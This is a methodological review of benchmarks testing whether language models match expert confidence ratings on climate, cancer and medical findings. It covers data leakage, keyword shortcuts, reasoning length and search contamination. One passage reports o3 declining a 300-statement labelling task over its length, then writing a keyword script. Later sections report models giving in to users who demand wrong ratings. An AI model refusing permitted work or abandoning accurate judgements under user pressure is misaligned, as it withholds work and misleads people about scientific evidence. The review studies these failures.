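The assumption that all steps between levels are equal can decide which model looks better. Suppose one model's only error is to rate a "low" statement "medium", and another's only errors are to rate two "high" statements "very high". With equal steps, the first model is better. But someone might reasonably think that the step from "low" to "medium" matters three times as much as the step from "high" to "very high", because it turns a finding with little support into one with some. The second model would then be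 better.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* presents the ranked probability score as suited to categories that can be ranked without measuring the distances between them. The score doesn't need those distances as input, but its formula gives every boundary between levels the same weight, so a model that is certain of the wrong level scores 1 if it is one level away, 2 if two away and 3 if three away. A tester can give some boundaries more weight, and an honest forecast will still have the best expected score.

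The simplest check is to recalculate the scores with several different spacings and see whether the conclusion changes. A tester can also report how many statements the model rated too high and how many too low, because these counts depend only on the order of the levels. In the ten-statement test, the model rated four statements too high and one too low.

### How good could a perfect model be?

If another team of experts might have chosen a different label, even an ideal model can match every label only through luck or prior exposure to the labels. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified teams would rate a certain statement "high" and 30 per cent would rate it "medium", and the published label comes from one team. The best single answer is "high", which will match the published label for about 70 per cent of such statements. A model that gives the exact probabilities instead has an expected Brier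 score of 0.42 and an expected ranked probability score of 0.21, and no forecast can have a better expected score on either measure.

A second team of experts would match the published labels 58 per cent of the time, which is less often than this model does. Both teams would choose "high" 49 per cent of the time and "medium" 9 per cent. So a model can match the labels more often than other experts do without knowing more than they do.

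The height of this ceiling is unknown for the IPCC's labels. The authors whom Kause and colleagues surveyed gave different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement, but each worked alone from a few words, whereas a chapter team reads and discusses the studies. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* acknowledges that nobody has given its test to experts and that even specialists might do badly on it, and suggests trying it on IPCC authors. Labels from the National Climate Assessment probably have a similar ceiling, since *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) cites research that found many of the IPCC's problems with uncertainty language in US government climate reports too.

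Measuring the ceiling would take more than a couple of extra teams. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies how people label emotions, warns that estimates of disagreement from only a few labels are biased. In the example above, a tester who asked two teams would see them agree on 58 per cent of the statements and put the ceiling for those at 100 per cent. The teams would split evenly on the rest, so the tester would put the ceiling there at 50 per cent. The average estimate would be 79 per cent, although the true ceiling is 70.

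Inconsistent labels also lower the slope. Suppose half the statements should be labelled "medium" (1) and half "high" (2), but experts give one in five of each the other label. A model that rates every statement correctly will average 1.2 on those labelled "medium" and 1.8 on those labelled "high", so its slope will be 0.6 instead of 1. The effect is smaller when the labels cover a wider range, but if the labels contain errors, those errors account for at least part of any slope below 1.

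If a model matches the labels far more often than a second team of experts plausibly could, the most likely explanation is label leakage, meaning that the model found or memorized the labels instead of judging the statements.

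## How well do models guess the confidence experts gave a single statement?

Several studies have measured how closely models match experts' confidence using the same set of questions, ClimateX, which Lacombe and colleagues built from IPCC reports. Given only the statement, the best general-purpose models chose the experts' confidence label about half the time. A model that could search the web chose the right label nine times in ten, but it could have found the labels online.

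### From IPCC reports to test questions

Lacombe and colleagues started with the full text of the three main volumes of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. A program split the text into sentences and kept each one that ended with a confidence label in brackets. For example, IPCC authors state that over three million years have passed since the planet last stayed at least 2.5 °C warmer than in 1850–1900 "(medium confidence)". The team hid the label and asked a model to choose it from low, medium, high and very high.

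The program found 8,094 sentences. The team held out 300 for testing:

| IPCC volume | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 20 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 95 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 25 | 55 | 55 | 35 | 170 |
| Limiting climate change | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| All | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 300 |

The other 7,794 form a training set, which supplies worked examples for prompts and material for training other programs.

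"Very low" is missing because statements with that label rarely reach the final reports. The method also excludes findings without a confidence label, such as the headline finding that humans have warmed the planet.

"Low" and "very high" labels must be rarer in the whole collection than in the test set, although Lacombe and colleagues describe the test set as representative. When they later trained a classifier on the other sentences, they had to repeat the ones with those labels to match the test set's mix. A model that seldom answers "low" or "very high" would therefore probably score better on a random sample of IPCC sentences than on ClimateX.

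### Sentences with more than one label

The layered claims in the collection are the sentences that carried several labels. An invented example is "Heavy rain has increased in most regions (high confidence), and floods have become more frequent in some (low confidence)." A program that reads only the final label would classify the whole sentence as "low".

The team corrected such sentences in the test set by hand. According to *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, an early description of the data, the team split 19 compound statements whose parts had conflicting labels and deleted six mid-sentence labels that repeated the final one. The rain sentence would become two questions, each with its own label. That makes the labels accurate, but no model sees the two halves together, so ClimateX can't show whether a model's certainty about the rain makes it more certain about the floods.

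Lacombe and colleagues used a program to delete surplus labels from the training sentences, and they don't mention splitting any of the sentences. If the rain sentence were in the training set, it could keep both assertions but only the label "low". At the test set's rate of 19 in 300, roughly 500 training sentences could have this fault. Training a model on them would teach it to give a layered claim the rating of its last part.

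### What GPT-4 got right in 2023

In June 2023, Lacombe and colleagues tested three commercial models. They told the models that each statement came from an IPCC report, or paraphrased one, and that climate scientists had rated it. They then asked for the scientists' rating. The models could answer "I don't know", but did so for at most 4 per cent of the statements.

GPT-4 scored 44.3 per cent from the instructions alone, and 47.0 per cent when the prompt also contained four worked examples, one for each level. It did much better on the middle levels than at the ends of the scale:

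| Expert label | Statements | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 100 | 57 | 61 |
| High | 100 | 68 | 66 |
| Very high | 50 | 6 | 9 |

Even when given examples, GPT-4 recognised only 14 of the 100 statements at the two ends of the confidence scale. This is a serious weakness for judging layered claims, where the widest differences in confidence between parts matter most.

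Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists scored 36.2 per cent on the same statements. Their average ratings rose by about 0.17 of a level for each level on the experts' scale, roughly half as much as GPT-4's did when it was given worked examples. But three people are a very small sample, and they took the test while the team was still finalising it.

On average, all three models overstated confidence in the "low" and "medium" statements. GPT-4's weak separation of the confidence levels could explain much of its error, but Cohere's Command XL was more clearly overconfident. Without examples, its average rating was between 2.1 and 2.3 for every expert label, on a scale where "high" is 2. It scored 31.0 per cent, less than it would have scored by answering "high" every time.

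The team also gave the models 337 sentences from outside climate science, including true statements, false ones and grammatical nonsense. GPT-4 rated the true statements 1.9 on average and the false ones 0.3, a gap of 1.6 levels. On ClimateX, without examples, its average ratings for "very high" and "low" statements differed by only 0.64 of a level. GPT-4 could tell true from false fairly well, but it was much worse at judging which of two plausible findings had more support. Assessing a layered claim requires the second skill, because the parts of the claim are often all plausible.

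### Did newer models do better?

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the same team ran the test again in 2025 with newer models. Researchers at Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory also used ClimateX that year, in *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025). They tested GPT-4.5 and three older OpenAI models, with and without worked examples. GPT-4.5 did better than its predecessors, and the highest score in the study was 51.33 per cent. The table gives a selection of results from all three studies, without web search:

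| System | Accuracy | Bias (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ClimateX | 53.7% | not reported |
| Best result in the Stony Brook study | 51.3% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples (2023) | 47.0% | +0.08 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0% | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3, small version | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.1% | +0.42 |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% | +0.18 |
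| Gemma, 7-billion-parameter version | 33.4% | +0.31 |
| Always "medium" or always "high" | 33.3% | −0.5 or +0.5 |

The team describes performance as markedly improved since early 2023, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-3.5, which scored 39.7 per cent in the new run. But Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled only five more of the 300 statements correctly than GPT-4 did at its best in 2023.

GPT-3.5's score also varied between the two studies. It scored 43.4 per cent without examples in 2023 and 3.7 percentage points lower in the later study, perhaps because the prompt or the model version had changed. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro is also 3.7 points, so one run of each is weak evidence that the newer model is better at this task.

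Accuracy can also hide how well a model separates the parts of a layered claim, which is the most important ability for this task. Mixtral's ratings rose by 0.36 of a level for each level on the experts' scale, slightly more than GPT-4's had in 2023. Mixtral matched fewer labels because it generally rated statements too high. With that excess subtracted, it might separate the parts of a claim about as well as GPT-4, despite its accuracy being nine points lower.

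The newest models with published ClimateX scores date from the first half of 2025 and are now well out of date. The closest test from 2026, by Koneru and colleagues, used claims from the US National Climate Assessment instead. Current models may do much better on ClimateX than the table suggests. But a higher score would be hard to interpret, because the IPCC sentences and the ClimateX file have been online for years, and newer models may have trained on both.

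### Judgement or memory?

Lacombe and colleagues already suspected in 2023 that the expert labels had leaked into the models' training data. The IPCC published its physical science volume in August 2021, a month before GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the other two volumes in 2022. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's ratings rose by 0.44 of a level for each one-level rise in the experts' confidence on statements from the first volume, but by only 0.19 on statements from the others. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference, 0.45 against 0.30. The team thought this strongly suggested that the models were recalling text from their training data.

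There are other possible explanations. The volumes cover different subjects, as the team notes, and the models' training data may include more about climate physics than about adaptation. The labels may also be more predictable in the first volume, since physical scientists told Kause and colleagues that they followed the IPCC's guidance more closely than social scientists and engineers did. And a report published a month before the cut-off had little time to spread across the web.

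Later results also suggest that the scores don't come mainly from memory. Training data from after 2022 could have included all three volumes, yet models trained on such data still chose the wrong label about half the time in 2025. They may have memorised some labels, but they can't have memorised most of them in a usable form.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, lets users limit how many tokens it can spend reasoning before it answers. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the team varied this limit from zero to the maximum of 24,576:

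| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy on ClimateX |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64 to 192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

A little reasoning improved accuracy slightly, more reasoning reduced it, and the maximum returned it to its starting level. The model also became more confident. Its average rating was 6 per cent too high with no reasoning and 21.3 per cent too high with a limit of 384 tokens. The team suggests that long chains of reasoning introduce false justifications or repeat themselves. Another reason may be that a confidence label depends on what researchers have studied and whether they agree, which a model can't work out by thinking harder about the statement.

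The team concludes that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but that is too strong because accuracy falls and then recovers. The peak of 45.0 per cent is the best of many settings, so luck probably raised it a little. The drop to 35.7 per cent is harder to dismiss, since it means 28 fewer correct answers than at the peak. But all the results come from one model.

The team found a similar pattern with IARC's cancer classifications. It asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which group IARC had assigned to each of 1,053 substances and other exposures. Without reasoning, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent and its overconfidence was 15.6 per cent. Accuracy fell to 62.4 per cent as soon as the team allowed some reasoning, and was 62.2 per cent with the maximum amount. Overconfidence rose to 35.6 per cent with up to 320 tokens of reasoning.

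"Overconfident" has a different meaning on IARC's scale. If Group 1 counts as the highest level of confidence, as the order of the groups implies, an overconfident model calls too many things carcinogenic, which someone worried about chemicals might call caution. The high accuracy is also hard to interpret, because nearly half the exposures are in Group 3 and many websites and safety documents list IARC's groups next to the names of the substances. A model can answer "asbestos, Group 1" from memory without judging any evidence.

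Studies of self-calibration disagree about the effect of reasoning. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned for longer, especially on questions they got wrong. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improved as the reasoning went on. It also reports that non-reasoning models improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

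More recently, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran GPT-5 on 200 multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but changed little at high effort, where it was 0.121.

These studies asked questions with known answers, and working through the steps helps a model answer some of them, such as arithmetic problems. The ClimateX result may therefore be due to the task of guessing expert opinion, or just to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody has published the same experiment with enough models to tell.

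### Clues in the wording

The 2025 study accidentally exposed another weakness of the test. The team gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a file with all 300 statements. o3 declined to label them, citing the length of the task. After repeated requests, it wrote a short program that labelled them by keyword. The program assigned "high" to statements containing "very likely", "medium" to those containing "suggest" and "low" to those containing "unlikely".

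The program scored 40.7 per cent without any knowledge of the climate. It outscored the three volunteers, GPT-3.5 in the same study and six of the seven open models. It got 22 more statements right than giving the same answer every time would have, which is probably too many to be luck.

A keyword search works because the authors' other expressions of uncertainty remain in the statement when the label is hidden. IPCC authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, so "very likely" is a good sign of a high rating. People use words like "suggest" when evidence is incomplete.

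The rule for "unlikely" doesn't fit the IPCC's language, because an unlikely outcome is different from an uncertain finding. If IPCC authors had high confidence that some disaster was very unlikely this century, the program would label that finding "low" because of the word "unlikely", two levels below the correct label, "high". A model that used the same shortcut would make the same error.

Lacombe and colleagues removed opening words such as "But" and "However" from 29 test sentences to avoid giving hints, and *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements* warns that models may pick up on linguistic cues. But they left in likelihood terms, partly because these are often the substance of the finding. Removing "very likely" from "sea level will very likely rise by half a metre" changes the claim.

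RoBERTa's 53.7 per cent may also depend heavily on wording. The team trained this language model, which has 355 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, on the 7,794 other ClimateX sentences. From these it could learn which phrases and topics tend to go with which labels. The training set may also have contained labelled near-copies of test sentences, because IPCC authors often repeat a finding in a chapter, a technical summary and the summary for policymakers. Lacombe and colleagues don't describe removing such copies.

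Neither result proves that larger models rely on wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 24 more statements correctly than o3's program, and it may have reached its answers differently. But a keyword search achieves most of Gemini's 48.7 per cent score, so that score is weak evidence that the model understands the state of climate science. Many layered claims in public debate would also lack these wording clues. For example, "the damage will wreck the world economy" contains no "suggest" or "very likely".

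### Did the search find evidence or the answer?

Web search produced by far the highest scores. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent when it could search for information about each statement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.3 per cent. *Think with Moderation*, an earlier version of the study, describes the task as essentially solved. The team concludes that models understand scientific claims well once they have the right evidence, and that developers should focus more on search than on longer reasoning.

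But the search could also have returned the label. A model could judge the sentence about temperatures three million years ago by finding studies of ancient climates and weighing how well they agree. It could more easily copy the answer by searching for the sentence, opening the IPCC report and reading the words "medium confidence" at the end. Lacombe and colleagues have also posted the whole collection, with its labels, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

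The published checks don't rule this out. The team tried nonsense sentences and satirical headlines, compared true statements with false ones, repeated the runs and reworded the prompts. They acknowledge that the models may have been trained on IPCC findings. They don't report checking whether the pages Gemini retrieved contained the labels, or running the test with IPCC pages blocked.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that search agents from the company Perplexity sometimes retrieved test answers. On one hard exam, the agents retrieved copies of the questions and answers from Hugging Face for about 3 per cent of the questions. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions across three tests fell by about 15 per cent. Agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so if Gemini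 did find the ClimateX labels, it probably found them in the IPCC reports or in pages that quote them.

Medical tests provide a closer comparison. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's provisional answers as it worked through exam questions. In 39 cases from one exam, the agent opened a page that revealed the answer, and the share of correct answers rose from 8 to 90 per cent at the next step. The 8 per cent figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted a step with no answer yet as wrong.

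Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the same exam. This barely affected its score, which was 97 per cent without search and 99 per cent with it. Finding answers online could raise scores far more on ClimateX, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers wrong without search.

Wang and colleagues also tested Valyu, an agent that seems to search a restricted set of sources. Valyu found no leaked answers to the exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78 per cent on PubMedQA, a test that draws its questions from published medical articles. Restricting the search to respectable sources didn't prevent leakage there, because the questions came from those sources. ClimateX has the same problem, since the best source on a statement is the report that contains its label.

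The size of the gain also points to leakage. Even a second team of experts would probably disagree with a fair number of the labels, so it would be surprising if a model that weighed the evidence itself matched 268 of the 300.

A model that copied the labels could still have failed to match all 300. The team had edited many of the test sentences, which makes them harder to find, and a chapter and a summary can give different ratings to versions of the same finding. A search can also fail. Leakage seems the likelier explanation for most of the improvement, though some may have come from real evidence, such as a passage explaining that few studies exist. Only the records of what Gemini retrieved, or a new run without access to the labels, could settle the question.

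Looking up the IPCC's rating is a good way for a chatbot to answer a user, and better than guessing, but it only works when the claim closely resembles a sentence in the report. The newspaper claim about warming, three degrees and a ruined world economy has no single rating. A model would have to divide it into parts, look for the IPCC's judgement on each, and detect that the part about coal plants has none.

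## Does evidence help, and does the judgement survive a user's objection?

A model given only a statement has to guess how strong the research behind it is. In ordinary use, chatbots can often search for studies or read documents that a user supplies, and users sometimes disagree with their answers. Researchers have tested whether evidence brings a model's ratings closer to the experts' ratings, and whether they stay as close when a user objects.

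### Rating a conclusion from the evidence for it

IPCC authors often end a section with a paragraph that begins "In summary" and gives their conclusions with confidence labels. Lu used a program to collect 612 such conclusions from the Sixth Assessment Report, hide their labels, and keep the paragraphs that led up to each one as evidence. The evidence was on average about 27 times as long as the conclusion. Models had to choose between low, medium and high confidence, because too few conclusions were labelled "very low" or "very high".

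Some of the conclusions were layered. In one, IPCC authors had high confidence that airborne particles recorded in ice cores influenced by northern mid-latitude emissions increased from 1700 until the late twentieth century and then declined. They had low confidence in observations of systematic changes elsewhere in the world. Lu split this conclusion into two questions with the same evidence. Such pairs are a good test of whether a model distinguishes confidence levels within a claim, because a model that judged only how well scientists have studied the topic would give both halves the same rating. But the published scores pool these pairs with all the other conclusions, so they don't show how often a model told the halves apart.

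In another condition, Lu withheld the evidence and told the models only which IPCC report and section the conclusion came from:

| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without | Macro-F1 with evidence | Macro-F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Always "high" | about 55% | about 55% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

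Evidence improved every model's accuracy, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Without it, no model did clearly better than a program that always answers "high". The two reasoning models scored 57 and 58 per cent, which Lu describes as substantially above that baseline, but with 612 questions the margin of error is about four points. Their macro-F1 scores, which give each level equal weight, support Lu's view better because they show that the models recognised some of the "low" and "medium" conclusions.

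Lu takes the drop in accuracy as a sign that the models were evaluating the evidence and not just remembering the IPCC's labels, but concedes that the test can't rule out memory. Memory could also explain the drop, because the evidence is the IPCC's own text, word for word, and a model that had memorised the report would probably recall a label more easily after reading the paragraphs before it than after reading a section heading.

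The evidence is also a summary by experts, who chose which studies to mention and how to describe them. A model can infer much about the rating from a phrase such as "some studies find an increase". Lu's results therefore show that models can turn an expert's summary into a rating, which is easier than weighing the studies themselves.

Lu also had the models write their own conclusions, which GPT-4o graded. Each model's average score for its confidence levels was between 4.87 and 4.98, apparently out of 5. But the same models had chosen the wrong level for at least a third of the conclusions in the first task, so testers should be wary of letting a language model grade confidence language.

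### "No difference" or "nobody knows"?

Models had to read the original research in a medical test called MedEvidence, by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* The test has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose volunteer experts find and combine the studies on a treatment. Each question asks whether some outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The models received the studies that the reviewers had used, some in full and some only as abstracts, and chose from five answers:

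| Answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
|---|---|
| Higher | The treatment increases the outcome, or may increase it |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may reduce it |
| No difference | There is no difference, or no significant one |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data to analyse |

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 per cent of the questions. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which means that there is no finding yet. They seldom chose that answer, and even the better models often confused it with "no difference", which is a finding.

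One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people in contact with a Covid-19 case at school. In the only trial, symptomatic infections were 0.96 times as frequent with daily testing, with a range of 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or about a fifth more. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections of all kinds uncertain because the ranges were wide and many test results were missing. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer.

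DeepSeek V3 sometimes made the opposite error. When two studies of surgical drainage seemed to conflict, it answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had combined the data and found no overall difference.

Models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain on the GRADE scale. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. But a second team of reviewers would probably also disagree with the first more often when the evidence was weak, which may explain part of the pattern.

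The team's other evidence for this conclusion is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 per cent of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41 per cent when none did. But DeepSeek V3 had also judged which answer each study supported, and a model that draws the same answer from every study separately will usually draw it from all of them together.

Telling models to note each study's design and grade its evidence before answering did not reliably help. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20 per cent.

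MedEvidence tests whether a model can identify when no conclusion is justified, but not whether it can judge how firm a conclusion is, because "reduces" and "may reduce" both count as "lower". The models it tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### From ranking to probability

Igoe and colleagues tested much newer models in October 2026. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, a model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment the model doesn't see. The benchmark therefore compares models' answers with experimental outcomes rather than expert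 opinion, but both tasks require a model to judge how much a set of results supports a claim.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were no better than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast.

The team also measured how far each new result moved a model's probability, and every model updated too far. The worst was an untrained open model, Qwen3, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates, measured in log odds, were about eight times too large, so a result that should move the odds from even to 2 to 1 would typically move them to about 200 to 1. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI had smaller errors. More evidence made every model more confident in the right answer on average, but a model that updates too far can still be badly wrong after one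 misleading study.

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the benchmark's hypotheses to improve calibration, producing a set of models called Ibis0. The reward for each answer was one minus its Brier score, so exaggerating confidence could not raise the expected reward.

With this reward, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell to about three percentage points. Another version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it, had a gap of about seven points but was the best at ranking, putting the true hypothesis first 82 per cent of the time. Its Brier score was 0.177, against 0.25 for the constant forecast.

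Some remedies are simpler than training. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50 per cent improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards, with a formula fitted to known outcomes, brought calibration close to that of Ibis0. But rescaling can't change the order of a model's answers, so it could correct a model that rates every part of a layered claim too high, but not one that rates the contested part above the settled one.

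Igoe and colleagues tested whether training carries over to new subjects by training the direct-output version on two of the three areas and testing it on the third. Measured by the Brier score, it kept between 26 and 70 per cent of the fully trained version's performance, depending on the area. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not, because it lacked the knowledge to tell which ones in the new area deserved higher probabilities.

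The team acknowledges that the benchmark's design makes calibration unusually easy to transfer between areas. Exactly half the hypotheses in each area are true, so a model that had learned only to stay near 50 per cent would be well calibrated in all three. Expert labels are rarely so balanced. In the US National Climate Assessment, for example, 76 per cent of the labelled claims are rated "high" or "very high". A model trained on one field's mix of labels could therefore be too cautious or too confident in another.

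### What happens when the user objects?

The National Climate Assessment is a report on climate change that US law requires. Its authors support each key message with three texts, which describe the evidence, the remaining research gaps and the reasons for their confidence rating. Koneru and colleagues used this structure in March 2026 to test whether evidence protects a model's rating from a user's objection. They took 770 claims from the fourth and fifth assessments and presented each at four levels of evidence:

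| Level | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | The claim alone |
| 2 | The claim and a description of the evidence |
| 3 | The same, plus uncertainties and research gaps |
| 4 | The same, plus the authors' account of their confidence |

At each level, the model rated the claim once with no objection and once with each of three kinds of objection. In the first, the user says they know the field and calls the evidence weak. In the second, the user says the rating looks wrong and asks whether the model is sure. In the third, the user says "multiple researchers" disagree. In all three, the user names a rating and ends with "Please rate it accordingly."

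The user always wanted the rating at the end of the scale farthest from the claim's label, which was "low" for claims labelled "high" or "very high" and "very high" for the others. A model that always obeyed would therefore get every claim wrong.

The team tested 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. More evidence generally improved their accuracy when the user did not object. When the user objected by citing other researchers, some models almost stopped answering correctly. Mistral-7B's accuracy when shown only the claim fell from 52.9 to 4.3 per cent (from about 407 correct answers to 33). Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 50.5 to 7.4 per cent.

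Mistral's first score was slightly below the 53.9 per cent it would have earned by always answering "high", so the drop in its score reflects compliance with the user's request more than a loss of good judgement.

The effect of each objection varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.8 per cent with no objection and 28.3 per cent when the user cited researchers, but only 14.7 per cent when the user asked whether it was sure. Two small versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored zero when the user cited researchers. The smallest version, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2 per cent with or without that objection, but this is almost exactly the share of claims labelled "high", so it may have answered "high" nearly every time.

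Larger models usually resisted better, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 36 per cent against the cited researchers, while Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 44.3 per cent. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the leading ones.

The probabilities behind the answers show how uncertain each model was. In every condition, Gemma-3-4B, one of the two that scored zero, concentrated its probability about as much as a split of 92 per cent on one level and 8 per cent on the next. So it seems to have adopted the user's rating with little sign of uncertainty. Mistral spread its probability much more widely.

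### Did the evidence protect the ratings?

These are the accuracies of four models, in per cent, when the user cited other researchers:

| Model | Claim alone | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

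All four models did best in the last column, where the text they saw contains the answer. That text is the authors' account of their confidence, which normally states the rating in the same words the model has to choose from. Success here shows that a model can find a rating in a document and stick to it when a user contradicts it. That ability is useful in a chatbot that searches the web, but it doesn't show that the model weighed any evidence.

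Even when given the authors' account, which contained the answer, Qwen2.5-32B scored only 66.5 per cent against the cited researchers. Some of its errors may come from misreading the account rather than giving in to the user. The account covers a whole key message, which can include several claims with different ratings, so a model must match each rating to its claim.

The middle columns are a better test of whether evidence helps a model keep its judgement, and the results there differ by model. A description of the evidence helped Mistral and Qwen considerably but made Llama and Gemma more likely to change their judgement when the user objected. Adding the research gaps then lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma by nearly five more points each and Mistral's by about two, but raised Qwen's by nearly three.

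Koneru and colleagues highlight the harm from listing research gaps, and suggest that isolated signs of uncertainty leave more room for the user's interpretation. That is plausible, since a user who calls the evidence limited can seem right when the document lists what scientists don't know. But Gemma had already lost ten points from the description of the evidence, twice as much as from the gaps. Longer prompts may also make models less reliable, and the experiment did not test the effect of adding unrelated text of the same length.

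The experts knew about the research gaps when they chose their rating, so a list of those gaps is not a reason to lower it. Findings with "very high" confidence have such lists too. If a model treats "scientists still don't know how fast" as a reason to doubt whether something is happening at all, it is extending doubt from an open part of the claim to a settled one.

### Why did the same models stand firm elsewhere?

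An objection can also push a model towards false balance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated", without saying that scientists reject the link.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this kind of retreat and did not find it when users expressed doubt in a single message. The study covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all of which also appear in the study by Koneru and colleagues. The results look contradictory, but the two experiments asked for very different things:

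| | Koneru and colleagues | Cheon |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Findings with confidence from low to very high | Settled findings and well-known myths |
| User's message | Names a wrong rating and tells the model to give it | Expresses doubt but asks the same question |
| Model's answer | One of four letters | Free text |
| Main measure | Share of ratings that match the experts' | Rate of phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or suggest two equal sides |

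A model could pass one test and fail the other without changing its judgement. It might write a firm paragraph about climate science for a doubtful user, and still pick "low" when the user tells it to. Cheon's models also had an easier task, because a model can learn from many web pages that human-caused warming and evolution are settled. Far fewer pages discuss whether a regional finding about farming or water deserves "medium" or "high" confidence.

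In Cheon's climate questions, Llama used consensus-asserting phrases nearly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical (a rate of 0.185, up from 0.066), and it did not hedge significantly more. Qwen's assertions increased by less than half as much, with a softer tone, and Mistral's responses barely changed. An independent judge comparing pairs of Llama's responses picked the one written for the sceptic as more assertive 64 per cent of the time, so the change was real but often slight.

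Cheon then tested whether a simple classifier could tell neutral from sceptical prompts using the models' internal activity. It did so perfectly for Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72 per cent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's position held steady because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism. The study by Koneru and colleagues fits this reading, since Mistral gave way almost completely when the user's demand was obvious.

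The models stayed firm, except for Llama on vaccines. When a sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases fell by 0.050, whereas it rose by 0.133 for climate myths. On plain facts about vaccines, Llama still became more assertive, but by less than half as much as on climate facts. Qwen reacted about equally to scepticism about climate facts and vaccine facts, so the weakness is specific to Llama.

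The fall is a warning sign but not proof of worse answers. A reply that explains how researchers tested for a link with autism could contain fewer phrases like "scientists agree" than one that merely appeals to authority, and still be the better rebuttal.

In longer conversations, with five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, going from 2.63 to 2.54. But it fell by 0.38 on statements of fact and rose by 0.50 on myths, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Cheon used only a modest number of questions for this part, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

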